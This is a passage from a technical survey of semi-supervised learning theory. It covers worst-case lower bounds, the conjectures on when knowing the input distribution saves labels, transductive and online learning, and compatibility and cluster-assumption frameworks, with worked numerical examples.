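again for small enough ε and δ. Here Ext(D) is the set of all distributions of labelled examples whose inputs follow D, with any labels at all, including noisy ones.

The supervised learner A has to be fixed before D, since otherwise one could build D into A and the conjectures would hold trivially with c = 1. The constant may depend on H but not on D, so the conjectures allow the saving to grow from one class to the next, as long as it is bounded for each class.

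For distributions with a density, Ben-David and colleagues proved the realizable conjecture for thresholds and the agnostic conjecture for thresholds and unions of d intervals. They thought these results would extend to other classes "in an obvious way". Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) later refuted the realizable conjecture in full generality, using a class that Dughmi and Pour describe.

Both conjectures compare the learners on the worst labelling rule for each D. Ben-David and colleagues show that comparing them on each labelling rule separately would let a supervised learner win by luck. For any threshold h, take the supervised learner that returns h whenever h fits its sample, and otherwise returns the left-most threshold with the fewest mistakes. It succeeds on every threshold with enough labels, but if h is the true threshold, it needs none. For any semi-supervised learner, there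 is therefore some problem on which a supervised learner does better only because its default guess is correct, which has nothing to do with the value of unlabeled data. Taking the worst case over labelling rules removes this advantage.

### Why the general lower bound survives

The results for thresholds hold for every D with a density. An older lower bound applies to any class of finite VC dimension, but only for specially chosen distributions. Dughmi and Pour note that this bound still holds when the learner knows D.

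The bound uses coin-flip labels again, but on inputs of unequal probability. Take eleven inputs that a class of VC dimension 11 can label in every possible way, and a learner with 100 labels. Let ten of these inputs have probability 1/100 each, with coin-flip labels, and let the eleventh have the remaining 90%. A given rare input is missing from the labelled sample with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the learner's expected error is at least

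10 × 0.01 × 0.37 × 0.5 ≈ 0.018.

The input distribution is the same however the coins land, so knowing it does not help. With VC dimension d and m labels, the same construction gives an expected error of about (d − 1)/(2em), where e is about 2.718. The construction needs rare inputs, because 100 labels would almost certainly cover all of ten equally common ones. The hard distribution therefore changes with m, but it does not depend on the labelling rule.

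Hanneke (2015) found a supervised learner that takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on different parts of the sample. Its expected error is of order d/m under every D, so the worst cases with and without knowledge of D differ by no more than a constant factor.

### Transductive learning

Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz proved the first minimax lower bounds for transductive learning in the realizable case. They assume that labeled inputs do not outnumber unlabeled ones (m ≤ u) and that H has finite VC dimension d ≥ 2. Then, for small ε and δ, a transductive learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε labels, the same order as a learner that must handle fresh inputs.

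For instance, suppose a pool contains 2,000 inputs and the class has VC dimension 17. Sixteen inputs occur once each, and the other 1,984 entries are copies of a seventeenth. A random half of the pool has labels. On average, eight of the sixteen rare inputs fall in the unlabeled half. If coin flips determined their labels, the learner mislabels an average of four of the 1,000 unlabeled inputs, even though it sees the whole pool.

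If m ≤ u, a single rare input has at least an even chance of falling in the unlabeled part. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz justify this condition on the ground that unlabeled data are cheaper than labeled data. When the unlabeled part is much larger than the labeled part, each rare input must have several copies to affect the error noticeably. The theorem also covers this case. If m is at least 9 and at least d − 1, the expected error on the worst pool is at least (d − 1)/(16m).

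That bound applies when the pool is fixed and the inputs to be labeled are chosen at random. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz also treat pools drawn independently from D. In that setting, Hanneke's supervised learner, which ignores the unlabeled inputs, matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. For fixed pools, Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz show only that choosing a classifier that fits all the labels comes within a factor of log(m + u) of the bound, and they leave open whether this factor is necessary.

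Their bounds for randomly drawn pools, which cover the realizable case, also apply to semi-supervised learners that have to label new inputs. For the agnostic case, Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz credit the first worst-case lower bounds to Lu's 2009 thesis, *Fundamental Limitations of Semi-Supervised Learning*.

### Whether the constant factor is real

Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz conclude that semi-supervised learning is "an impossible endeavour" without assumptions connecting the inputs to the labels. This conclusion is stronger than their theorems, which show only that the number of labels needed in the worst case grows at the same rate for supervised and semi-supervised learners. That would still be true if semi-supervised learners needed half as many labels. A hospital that pays radiologists to read scans would save considerably by needing 3,000 labels instead of 6,000.

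Helmbold and Long (2012), in *New Bounds for Learning Intervals with Implications for Semi-Supervised Learning*, proved a gain of this kind for thresholds, which they call initial intervals. They measure the expected error after m labelled examples, for the worst combination of D and threshold. A learner that knows D can achieve an error of about 1/(2m). A learner that does not know D has a worst-case error of at least about 1/(√e · m), or 0.607/m. Knowing D therefore reduces the worst-case error by at least 16%. For nearly two decades before this result, the best achievable error without knowledge of D was known only to lie between 1/(2m) and 1/m.

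The learner that knows D uses the midpoint rule. To bound this rule's error, Helmbold and Long join the ends of the interval from 0 to 1 to form a circle, which the m labelled inputs cut into m arcs. Averaged over all rotations of the sample, the true threshold falls in an arc of length g with probability g, and the midpoint then misses it by at most about g/4 on average. Each arc therefore contributes at most g²/4 to the error. The squared lengths of m random arcs add up to 2/(m + 1) on average, so the expected error is at most 1/(2m + 2). With 999 labels, this bound is 0.0005, compared with 0.001 for the right-most-point rule.

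They also extend the rescaling trick to distributions in which single inputs have positive probability. If an input has probability 0.2, the learner moves each copy of it to a random position in an interval of length 0.2. The resulting inputs are uniform, so the guarantee for the uniform distribution holds for every D. A guarantee for a D of this kind may not hold for the uniform distribution, because such a D can be easier.

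For the lower bound, Helmbold and Long put a small heap of probability, 1/(2m), on a single input at the true threshold, and spread the rest evenly. A coin flip decides which side of the threshold the heap is on. There are two main cases:

- With probability of about 61%, the heap does not occur in the labelled sample. A learner that does not know D then has no idea where the heap is and mislabels it half the time. This adds 1/(4m) to the error of 1/(2m) on the evenly spread inputs.
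- With probability of about 30%, the heap occurs exactly once, and the learner cannot tell it apart from the other examples. Its error is then about 1/(2m).

Weighted by their probabilities, these errors sum to 0.607/m. A learner that knew D would see the heap and could guess that the threshold was next to it, but the guarantee of 1/(2m) does not depend on that guess, because it holds for every pairing of a threshold with a distribution.

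An expected error of 0.0005 takes about 1,000 labels if D is known and at least about 1,213 if it is not. The best supervised error could still lie anywhere between 0.607/m and 1/m, so these bounds do not settle whether knowing D can save half the labels, as Ben-David and colleagues conjectured for high-confidence guarantees.

Taking the midpoint without knowing D does not work in general. The maximum-margin rule, which does not use D, puts the threshold halfway by ordinary distance between the two nearest examples with opposite labels. Helmbold and Long give a counterexample with inputs at 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, where half of any input is still larger than the next one. If the nearest example with label 0 is some way above the true threshold, the rule therefore wrongly gives label 1 to every unseen input between them. Its worst-case error is about 1/m, twice that of the midpoint by share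 of inputs.

In this problem, knowing D helps because inputs are concentrated at the boundary between classes, where a learner that doesn't know D cannot detect them. The cluster assumption predicts the opposite, that few inputs lie near this boundary.

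## Input distributions for which knowledge saves many labels

When D has a density, knowing D saves at most about half of the labels needed to learn thresholds. For other classes the saving can be far larger, and under some input distributions it has no limit. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) proved this in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* by comparing learners one input distribution at a time. They counted labels as Ben-David and colleagues did, and asked how large the ratio of the supervised learner's count to the idealised learner's can get as D varies.

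They prove three theorems, all for the realizable case:

- If H is finite and contains the two constant classifiers, some supervised learner needs at most O(ln |H|) times as many labels as the idealised learner, under every D. If H is infinite but has finite VC dimension d, the factor is O(d · log(1/ε)).
- No single constant works for all classes. For one sequence of classes with growing VC dimension, the factor grows without limit.
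- For one class of infinite VC dimension and one family of distributions, the factor is infinite. A semi-supervised learner needs on the order of 1/ε² + log(1/δ)/ε labels under every D in the family. For any supervised learner and any number of labels, the family contains a D under which that learner does barely better than guessing.

In the realizable conjecture of 2008, the factor depends only on H. The first theorem confirms the conjecture for finite classes, provided that H contains both constant functions and the supervised learner is allowed error 2ε when the idealised learner has error ε. For infinite classes of finite VC dimension, the theorem gives a weaker result, because the factor also contains log(1/ε) and so grows slowly as the target error shrinks. The conjecture is false for classes of infinite VC dimension. The theorems do not address the agnostic case, which Golovnev and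 colleagues still listed as a topic for future work in 2019.

### Why the error has to double

Darnstädt and colleagues note that no such bound holds without the doubled error, even for simple classes. Suppose H consists of two classifiers that disagree only on three inputs, a, b and c, and that D gives two of these inputs probability 0.9ε each and the third probability zero. A learner that knows D can follow one classifier on the first of the two inputs and the other on the second. Its error is 0.9ε whichever classifier is true, so it needs no labels.

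A supervised learner does not know which two of the three inputs matter under D. Any labeling it chooses agrees with the same classifier on at least two of them, and if those are the two that matter, its error may be 1.8ε. To avoid this, it needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε labels, while a learner that knows D needs none, so no constant factor bounds the gap. If the supervised learner only has to reach an error of 2ε, however, 1.8ε is good enough.

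To prove the bound for finite classes, let s be the smallest distance of at least 2ε, under D, between two classifiers in H, and take a pair at that distance. No prediction rule has error below ε against both, so even the idealised learner needs a labelled example on which they differ. With probability (1 − s)^m, the two classifiers agree on all m of its examples, and it then picks wrongly half the time.

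A supervised learner can return any classifier in H that fits its labels. After ln(|H|/δ)/s labels, whichever classifier it returns is within s of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. That classifier is then also within 2ε of the truth, because no two classifiers in H are at a distance between 2ε and s.

With 1,000 classifiers, ε = 0.01, s = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the idealised learner needs at least 114 labels to reach error 0.01, and 496 labels bring the supervised learner to 0.02. The ratio is less than 4.4. (The proof needs the two constant classifiers only when s is close to 1, where the supervised learner predicts the majority label instead.)

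### One fair coordinate among many

The classes with an unbounded factor are the projections, where an input is a string of n bits and each of the n classifiers outputs one of those bits. Golovnev and colleagues use a family of distributions in which one coordinate is fair, meaning it equals 1 with probability 1/2, and every other coordinate independently equals 1 with probability ε. Here ε is a parameter of the distribution, not the target error.

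Suppose there are 10^12 coordinates, ε is 0.01, and the true classifier copies the fair coordinate. A supervised learner has ten labelled inputs, five of them positive. A given wrong coordinate matches all ten labels with probability 0.01^5 × 0.99^5, or about 9.5 × 10^−11, so about 95 wrong coordinates match by chance.

The five positive labels already show that the target is the fair coordinate, because a coordinate with a 1% chance of being 1 would hardly ever be 1 five times out of ten. But the learner doesn't know which coordinate is the fair one. The 96 candidates have identical values on all ten inputs, so the learner can't use the sample to tell them apart. If it picks one at random, its choice is almost certainly wrong, and a wrong coordinate has error 1/2.

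A hundred unlabeled inputs are enough to identify the fair coordinate, because it equals 1 in about fifty of them and the chance that any other coordinate equals 1 in even twenty-five is negligible. The learner then checks a few labels against the fair coordinate. If all of them match, it predicts the value of that coordinate, and otherwise it always predicts 0. When the target is some other coordinate, each label differs from the fair coordinate with probability about 1/2, so at least one of five labels differs with probability about 31/32, and always predicting 0 has error 0.01. The number of labels needed does not depend on n. Any two projections that include the fair coordinate form a 2ε-cover of the whole class.

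Instead of picking a single coordinate, however, a supervised learner can predict 1 on a new input whenever any of the 96 candidates equals 1. The 95 wrong candidates contribute only about one 1 on average, so an extra 1 from the fair coordinate is often noticeable, and the error falls to about 0.31. With 10^16 coordinates, about 951,000 wrong ones match the ten labels. On a new input, about 9,500 of these equal 1, with a standard deviation of 97. An extra 1 from the fair coordinate is then barely detectable, and the lowest achievable error is 0.498.

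Darnstädt and colleagues use the same counting argument to cover learners that may return any rule. Dudley and colleagues had proved a similar separation in 1994, but only for learners that must return a member of H. In Darnstädt and colleagues' slightly more complicated distributions, the i-th most common coordinate equals 1 with probability 1/log₂(3 + i), and the learner does not know the order.

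The theorem of Golovnev and colleagues puts a number on the gap. If ε is below 1/4 and n is at least 600/ε³, then for every supervised learner with at most

ln n / (3 ln(1/ε))

labels, some distribution in the family and some target give it an error above 1/16 with probability more than 1/16. The number of labels needed by a learner that knows D does not grow with n. Since the VC dimension of the projections is log₂ n, rounded down, the gap is of the same order as the VC dimension when ε and δ are constants. This matches the upper bound of Darnstädt and colleagues, which Golovnev and colleagues quote without its log(1/ε).

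The constants are very loose. For n = 10^12 coordinates and ε = 0.01, the theorem applies only to learners with at most two labels, and ruling out learners with ten would require 10^60 coordinates. For a learner that knows D, the proven bound is about 4,160 labels, although five are enough. The proven bounds alone show a benefit from knowing D only at about 10^25,000 coordinates. In the example, knowing D already helps at 10^12 coordinates, but only modestly, and doubling the number of labels a supervised learner needs requires squaring the number of coordinates.

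Golovnev and colleagues observe that the 2008 results concern either classes of VC dimension at most 1 or distributions whose ε-covers are about as large as they can be, so those results do not show this benefit. Knowledge of D saves many labels when the VC dimension is large and the cover is small, as it is for the projections.

It is unclear how common such classes are. Projections are special cases of conjunctions, decision lists and half-spaces, which are all standard classes, but these larger classes need not have the same gap, because they also contain more classifiers to tell apart when D is known. The class of all functions, for example, has no gap. Golovnev and colleagues leave the size of the gap open for conjunctions and half-spaces, where it could be anywhere between a constant and order n.

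A learner can achieve this saving without knowing D if it has enough unlabeled inputs. For the distributions of Darnstädt and colleagues, about log(n/δ)/ε suffice. They also cite a result by Balcan and Blum that covers every class of finite VC dimension d. With on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² unlabeled inputs, a learner can estimate the disagreement distances, and it then needs about as many labels as one that builds a cover from D itself.

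### Smart learners

The upper bounds leave open whether one supervised learner could match the idealised learner under most distributions. Darnstädt and Simon (2011) called a supervised learner "smart" if it does about as well under each D as if it had known D. For finite classes, they proved that some supervised learner stays within a constant factor of the best learner for the vast majority of pairs of a target and an input distribution. "Majority" is measured by a prior over the distributions, fixed in advance, and the proof treats the choice of learner and distribution as a zero-sum game. The projections show that a better proof could not eliminate the exceptions.

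Dughmi and Pour argue that some of the lost savings should not count against a supervised learner. Their example is a class on n points in which each classifier gives all but √n of the points the same label. With n = 10,000, at most 100 points have the minority label. Under the uniform distribution, a learner that predicts the most frequent label it has seen has an expected error of only 0.02 after seeing one label.

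Now suppose D is uniform on just 1,000 of the points, including all 100 with the minority label. The same learner's expected error is 0.18. Ten unlabeled inputs hardly distinguish the two cases, because all ten are probably different in both. A hundred inputs contain about five repeated pairs on average in the smaller set, but only about 0.5 in the full one. So with roughly √n or more unlabeled inputs, a user can check that D is close to uniform and that the learner's error is in fact low. With fewer, the error may still be low, but nobody could know this before collecting labels.

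Dughmi and Pour define when an error rate is certifiable. A certifier is a function that takes m unlabeled inputs and returns an estimate of a learner's error with m labels. It is sound if, under every input distribution, including those the learner was not built for, its average output is at least the learner's error on the worst labelling rule. An error rate ε(D, m) is certifiable if, for each input distribution D, some learner tailored to D has a sound certifier whose average output under D is at most ε(D, m).

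A supervised learner A is *relatively smart* if there are a constant α and a function σ such that

ε_A(D, σ(m, η)) ≤ α · ε(D, m) + η

for every certifiable rate, every D, every m and every η between 0 and 1. The left side is A's error with σ(m, η) labels. The learner may therefore use more labels than its competitor and have a somewhat larger error, but the same α and σ must work for all input distributions.

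### The quadratic cost

With this weaker benchmark, the infinite gap disappears. Dughmi and Pour prove that a supervised learner, the one-inclusion graph learner of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1994), is relatively smart for every class, with σ(m, η) = e·m²/η and α = e. Given a pool of inputs with all labels but one, this learner chooses its prediction of the missing label to minimise the worst-case share of errors over all choices of which label is missing.

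The square comes from the birthday paradox. Let a pool consist of M inputs drawn from D, where M is a large multiple of m². If we then draw m inputs at random from the pool, we are unlikely to draw any input more than once. For m = 100 and M = 100,000, the chance of a repeat is about 5%. A certifier that receives m inputs can therefore hardly tell D from the uniform distribution on the pool. To be sound, it must allow for the tailored learner's error on the pool, even if that learner does well on D. With about M labels, the one-inclusion graph learner comes within a factor of e of the best achievable error on such a pool.

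No supervised learner can do much better than this, so the exponent 2 is essentially right. To prove the lower bound, Dughmi and Pour construct a very large collection of sets of n inputs, with little overlap between any two sets. Each set has its own classifier, which assigns random-looking labels inside the set and label 1 everywhere else. A learner that knows D is uniform on a set S only has to choose between S's classifier and a constant, because all other classifiers are nearly constant on S. Slightly more than √n inputs are enough to certify its low error. A learner that does not know S does little better than guess on unseen inputs until it has nearly n labels, because so many sets and labellings fit what it has seen.

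The benchmark is strict in that the certifier receives only as many unlabeled inputs as the learner has labels, although unlabeled inputs are usually plentiful. With enough coordinates, the benchmark gives no credit for the saving in the projections example, because five inputs cannot rule out a distribution D concentrated on a few dozen inputs, among which many coordinates would look fair. A larger unlabeled sample, of order log n, could rule this out. A hospital with a million unlabeled scans might still be able to verify a gain that is not certifiable under this benchmark.

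The results are less regular when D comes from a restricted family. For example, if every input carries a tag naming the distribution it came from, one input identifies D, and a supervised learner that reads the tag does as well as one that knew D from the start. A learner that returns an arbitrary classifier fitting its labels ignores the tags and may gain nothing from them. Dughmi and Pour construct a family for which no learner is relatively smart, although such learners exist for each distribution in the family and for the set of all distributions. Enlarging a family can make the task easier because certifiers must be sound for more distributions, which weakens the guarantees the learner must match.

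### Paying in unlabeled inputs

In their second paper of 2026, Dughmi and Pour show that the one-inclusion graph is not essential. Any learner that returns a member of H fitting all its labels is relatively smart, again at quadratic cost. (They report that GPT-5.6 Pro found a first, slightly weaker version of the proof, and that they rederived and wrote up the final one themselves.)

A set of m inputs can be labeled in at most 2^m ways, so a learner given those inputs has at most 2^m different outputs. If the learner has low error on a pool whichever classifier in H is the true one, H cannot contain many more than 2^m classifiers that differ substantially on that pool. H therefore has a small cover on the pool, and on the order of m² labels are enough to eliminate every classifier in H with a large error.

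A semi-supervised learner can avoid the extra labels. It pools its unlabeled inputs, its labeled inputs and the new input to be classified. It computes the best possible learner for the uniform distribution on that pool with m labels, and uses it to classify the new input. The semi-supervised learner competes with every certifiable rate using m labels and about 2m²/η unlabeled inputs. The table gives the guarantees for m = 100 and η = 0.05.

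| Learner | Labels | Unlabeled inputs | Error at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-inclusion graph | about 544,000 | none | 2.72 × certifiable rate + 0.05 |
| Any member of H that fits the labels | about 52 million | none | 128 × certifiable rate + 0.05 |
| Semi-supervised, with pooled inputs | 100 | 404,000 | certifiable rate + 0.05 |

The guarantee in the middle row is empty unless the certifiable rate is below about 0.7%, and its constants could probably be much smaller.

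The semi-supervised learner may need an enormous amount of computation to find the best learner for a pool. Dughmi and Pour show that no efficient general-purpose method can achieve the same saving. They consider learners that have access to H only through an oracle, which takes any list of labelled inputs and returns a member of H with the fewest mistakes on the list. A learner that makes only polynomially many calls to this oracle cannot be relatively smart for every class using substantially fewer than m² labels, even if it is told D exactly.

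The proof starts with a class of nearly constant labellings on n points, like the one above but with more minority labels, and adds a single random labelling f. A learner that knows f can choose between f and the two constants with few labels. A learner with only the oracle first has to find f. The oracle breaks ties in favour of the nearly constant labellings, so it returns f only if f makes strictly fewer mistakes on the list than all of them.

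Very few labellings can win in this way on a given list. Suppose that f and f′ both win and disagree on almost all points. Consider two labellings that copy f and f′ wherever those two agree, with one assigning 0 and the other 1 to all remaining points. Both are nearly constant, so both belong to the class. They make as many mistakes in total as f and f′ do, so f and f′ cannot both beat them. Any two labellings that win on the same list must therefore agree on more points than the number of minority labels the class allows. They may still disagree on most points, but a set of labellings in which every pair agrees this much contains only an exponentially small share of all 2^n labellings. Polynomially many calls will almost certainly miss f, so the learner can only guess the labels of points it has not seen.

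The barrier applies to methods that must work for every class. For the class of projections, a learner can find the fair coordinate without an oracle by counting the ones in each coordinate.

### Online learning with the inputs known in advance

In all these results, the inputs are random draws from D, but in online learning an adversary chooses them. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before seeing the correct one, trying to make as few mistakes as possible. The adversary can choose any inputs and labels as long as some classifier in H fits them all.

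For thresholds on the line, the adversary can force a mistake in every round by choosing an input between the right-most 1 and the left-most 0 so far. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force from the best learner. It is infinite for thresholds, although their VC dimension is 1.

*A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) studies a version, introduced by Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour in 1997, in which the adversary must announce the whole sequence of inputs at the start. This gives the learner all the information that unlabeled inputs could provide, including their order. With 1,023 different inputs on the line, thresholds allow only 1,024 labellings. A learner that always predicts with the majority of the labellings still possible eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes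 at most ten mistakes instead of 1,023. The adversary can force all ten by announcing the middle input first, then the two quarter points, then the eighths, and so on.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that only three growth patterns are possible when the learner knows the sequence:

- If the VC dimension is infinite, the adversary can force a mistake on every input.
- If the VC dimension is finite but the Littlestone dimension is infinite, as for thresholds, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to log n.
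- If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit.

For thresholds, knowing the inputs in advance reduces the worst case from n mistakes to about log₂ n, with no assumption about how labels relate to inputs. With random draws, the saving for the same class was at most about half. The saving is larger online because an adversary normally chooses each input based on the labels so far, and it can't do this once the sequence is announced.

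For classes of finite Littlestone dimension d, the learner makes at most d mistakes whether or not it knows the sequence. The 1997 paper gave classes for which knowing the sequence reduces the number of mistakes by a factor of 3/2. It also proved that, for long sequences, the number of mistakes is always at least on the order of √(log d), even when the learner knows the sequence. Hanneke and colleagues raised that lower bound to order log d.

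## Compatibility and the cluster assumption

The savings in the last two sections came from knowing the inputs, without assuming anything about how labels relate to them. People who use semi-supervised methods usually do assume a relation, for example that the boundary between two classes will not cut through a dense group of inputs. *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Balcan and Blum, 2009) makes that assumption part of the learning problem. The learner must specify both a hypothesis class H and a notion of compatibility, which scores how well a classifier fits the unlabeled inputs.

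### Scoring a classifier without labels

A compatibility function χ gives each classifier h a score χ(h, x) between 0 and 1 at each input x. The average score over the input distribution D is the compatibility of h with D, and the shortfall from 1 is its *unlabeled error rate*:

err_unl(h) = 1 − E[χ(h, x)], with x drawn from D.

In the two-clump example, let a threshold's compatibility with an input be 1 if the input is more than 0.25 away and 0 otherwise. The threshold's unlabeled error rate is the share of inputs within 0.25 of it. The threshold 1.5 has rate 0 because no inputs lie that close to it, while the threshold 0.5 has rate 0.25. A threshold at −1, which gives every input label 0, also has rate 0. Full compatibility therefore leaves three possible labelings of the inputs (all 0, all 1, or a different label for each clump), and labeled examples are needed to choose among them.

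Many other beliefs fit the same form. In graph-based methods, edges join inputs that probably share a label, and a labelling's unlabeled error rate is the share of edges whose ends it labels differently. If the word "plant" occurs twice in a document, both uses probably have the same meaning, either factory or tree, so a classifier is less compatible if it assigns them different meanings. With two views, the rate can be the share of inputs on which the two views' classifiers disagree.

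Balcan and Blum require the compatibility score to be an average over inputs, or over small groups of inputs, so that it can be estimated from a finite sample. The width of the widest margin that contains no inputs would not qualify, because we cannot tell from a small sample whether a margin contains no inputs or very few.

### What the labels still have to do

The basic bound covers a finite class H that contains the true rule, where the true rule has unlabeled error rate 0. Write H(ε) for the set of hypotheses with unlabeled error rate at most ε. To reach error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

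u = (1/ε) · [ln |H| + ln(2/δ)] unlabeled inputs and

m = (1/ε) · [ln |H(ε)| + ln(2/δ)] labels.

The learner returns any hypothesis that fits all the labels and is compatible with every unlabeled input. A hypothesis with unlabeled error rate above ε is compatible with all u unlabeled inputs with probability at most (1 − ε)^u, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2 the unlabeled inputs rule out every hypothesis outside H(ε). The labels then rule out the inaccurate hypotheses within H(ε) by the same argument.

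Suppose H has 2^20 members, about a million, and H(ε) has 16. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 176 unlabeled inputs and 65 labels, compared with 169 labels for a learner without unlabeled data. H(ε) includes nearly compatible hypotheses as well as fully compatible ones, so if 16 hypotheses have rate 0 but 1,024 have a rate of 0.1 or less, the label bound rises from 65 to 107.

The bound can also overestimate the number of labels needed. If any two of the 16 remaining hypotheses disagree on at least half of the inputs, each label eliminates a given wrong hypothesis with probability at least 1/2, and ten labels are enough. Balcan and Blum count this as a separate benefit of unlabeled data, because the number of labels no longer has to grow like 1/ε.

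How much unlabeled data reduces the number of labels needed depends on how the inputs are distributed, as well as on whether the assumption is true. If the inputs were spread evenly over one long interval, every threshold well inside it would have the same unlabeled error rate, so compatibility would not help to choose between them.

When the true rule has a positive unlabeled error rate t, the learner chooses the most compatible hypothesis that fits all the labels. The label bound then uses H(t + 2ε) instead of H(ε). The learner also needs more unlabeled inputs, because it has to estimate rates rather than find a single violation. In the example, the number rises from 176 to about 3,650.

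For infinite classes, the VC dimension is often a poor replacement for the size of the surviving set, because it doesn't shrink when incompatible hypotheses are removed. The thresholds in the gap between the clumps still have VC dimension 1, although they all label the clumps in the same way. Balcan and Blum therefore count how many ways the survivors can label a random sample. For the fully compatible thresholds, this number is at most three however large the sample is, whereas the full class of thresholds can label m different inputs in m + 1 ways. The required size of the unlabeled sample also depends on how complex the compatibility notion is, and this notion can be far more complex than the class H.

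### The ε-cover objection

Ben-David and colleagues, responding to earlier versions of this framework, pointed out that if the assumption is wrong, more labels may not reduce the error. Let H′ be the set of hypotheses the learner retains. If H′ contains no ε-cover of H, some h in H is more than ε away from every member of H′. When h is the true rule, any hypothesis the learner returns from H′ has error above ε, however many labels the learner has.

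The threshold 0.5 in the two-clump picture is such a target, because a learner that keeps only the three fully compatible choices can never get its error below 1/4. But if H′ does contain an ε-cover, the learner could have used that cover without any assumption about labels. So a learner with no reason to believe the assumption gains nothing from compatibility beyond the covers of Benedek and Itai.

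The argument is correct, but it applies to a learner that permanently discards incompatible hypotheses. Balcan and Blum describe a safeguard. The learner lists the hypotheses in order of compatibility, lists them again in an order fixed in advance, and merges the two lists by alternating between them. The true rule's position in the merged list is at most twice its position in whichever list ranks it higher. Since the label bound grows with the logarithm of the position, the safeguard adds about (ln 2)/ε labels, or seven at ε = 0.1.

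Ben-David and colleagues also complain that the approach provides no way to verify its assumption. This seems too strong for the 2009 version. If one of the 16 most compatible hypotheses fits 58 labels without a mistake, its error is at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, whether or not the true rule is compatible. If none of the 16 fits, the learner knows it must look further down the list, but it can't know this before obtaining the labels.

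Safeguards of this kind also have limits. Mey and Loog recount a result by Krijthe and Loog (2018) on learners that must label a given pool of inputs. For a broad family of classifiers, under mild conditions, there is always some labelling of the pool for which the semi-supervised learner does worse on that pool than its supervised counterpart.

### Clusters as level sets

The cluster assumption is the most common belief about compatibility. In Seeger's informal version, two inputs should have the same label if some path between them stays in regions of relatively high density. Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption*, turned this into a definition. Let p be the density of the inputs. For a level λ > 0, the level set

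Γ(λ) = {x : p(x) ≥ λ}

contains the inputs where the density is at least λ. Its connected pieces T₁, T₂ and so on are the clusters. The assumption is that the best label, meaning the more probable one, is the same throughout each T_j. The labels themselves may be noisy, and different clusters may have the same best label.

A lower λ makes the assumption stronger. Suppose the gap in the two-clump picture contains some inputs, with 40% of all inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, 20% between 1 and 2, and 40% between 2 and 3, so that the density on the three intervals is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. At λ = 0.5 there are no clusters, and the assumption does not restrict the labels. At λ = 0.3 there are two clusters, and the best label may change anywhere between them. At λ = 0.1 the whole stretch from 0 to 3 is one cluster, and every input in it must have the same best label. Rigollet leaves λ to the user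 as a measure of confidence in the assumption, and notes that choosing it from data would require labels and give much worse bounds.

If connected pieces alone defined the clusters, a very thin bridge could join two groups that should count as separate, and a very thin crack could split one group in two. Rigollet therefore rules out very thin parts and merges pieces that lie closer together than a chosen distance.

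The cluster assumption is easy to confuse with *smoothness*, the assumption that inputs close to each other probably share a label. If "close" refers to ordinary distance, a supervised learner can use smoothness without any unlabeled data. The cluster assumption depends on where the inputs are dense. If they are dense all the way from 0.05 to 0.95, those two points must have the same best label, while 0.95 and 1.05 may have different ones if they lie in different clusters. Mey and Loog describe clusters as a way of using unlabeled data to redefine which inputs count as close.

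*Low-density separation* means that the boundary should run where inputs are sparse. Rigollet calls this another interpretation of the cluster assumption, and Mey and Loog call it a special case. As a rule for placing the boundary, however, it goes further than the cluster assumption, which keeps the boundary out of regions where the density is at least λ but leaves its position elsewhere to be learned from labels. A learner that puts the boundary at the point of lowest density fixes that position without labels. In 2020, Mey and Loog knew of no work that had formalised low-density separation directly and proved guarantees for it.

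### Fast learning inside the clusters

When the learner knows the clusters, Rigollet's method takes a majority vote of the labels in each one. Let w_j be the share of inputs in cluster T_j multiplied by the more likely label's average lead in probability over the other label there. If T_j contains 40% of inputs and the more likely label has probability 0.9 throughout, the lead is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and w_j is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A wrong vote in T_j adds exactly w_j to the excess error.

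To bound the chance of a wrong vote, count each labelled example as +1 if it lies in the cluster and has the better label, −1 if it lies there and has the other label, and 0 if it lies elsewhere. The average count has expected value w_j, and the vote can go wrong only if the average falls short of that by at least w_j. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray, limits the probability of this and gives an excess error inside the clusters of at most

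2 · Σ_j w_j · exp(−m·w_j²/2).

For two clusters with w_j = 0.32, the bound falls from 0.0077 with 100 labels to 0.00005 with 200, whereas an error of order 1/m would only halve.

The bound is very loose for small clusters. Suppose a cluster contains 1% of inputs, all with the same label, and the learner has 1,000 labelled examples. The vote fails only if none of them falls in the cluster, which has probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, but the exponential factor in the bound is 0.95. The bound is this loose because w_j would also be 0.01 for a cluster containing all the inputs with an average lead of 1%, and it has to cover that case too, which is much harder.

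Tan and Zang (2026), in *High-dimensional Semi-supervised Classification via the Fermat Distance*, also assume that the probability of label 1 stays a fixed distance away from 1/2 everywhere inside the clusters, along with some regularity conditions. They prove that, in the worst case, no method can make the excess error inside the clusters fall faster than exponentially in the number of labels.

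In practice, a learner must first find the clusters. Rigollet's method estimates the density from unlabeled inputs and keeps the regions where the estimate exceeds λ by a small margin, so that estimation errors rarely join separate clusters. It then removes stray thin parts, merges pieces that nearly touch, and takes a vote among the labels in each cluster. The excess error now has an additional term that shrinks only as a power of the number of unlabeled inputs u. If the density is fairly smooth (roughly, two bounded derivatives) and crosses the level λ at a steady slope, halving this term takes about 16 times as many unlabeled inputs in 4 dimensions and about 4,000 times as many in 20. For the additional term to shrink as fast as the exponential one, u has to grow exponentially with the number of labels.

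### No faster rate outside them

The assumption imposes no condition on inputs outside the clusters, such as the 20% between 1 and 2 in the example. Rigollet proves that unlabeled data cannot improve the rate outside the clusters when every input distribution in one set may occur with every labelling rule in another. The usual lower bounds for supervised learning need only one well-chosen D, so they also apply to a learner that knows D.

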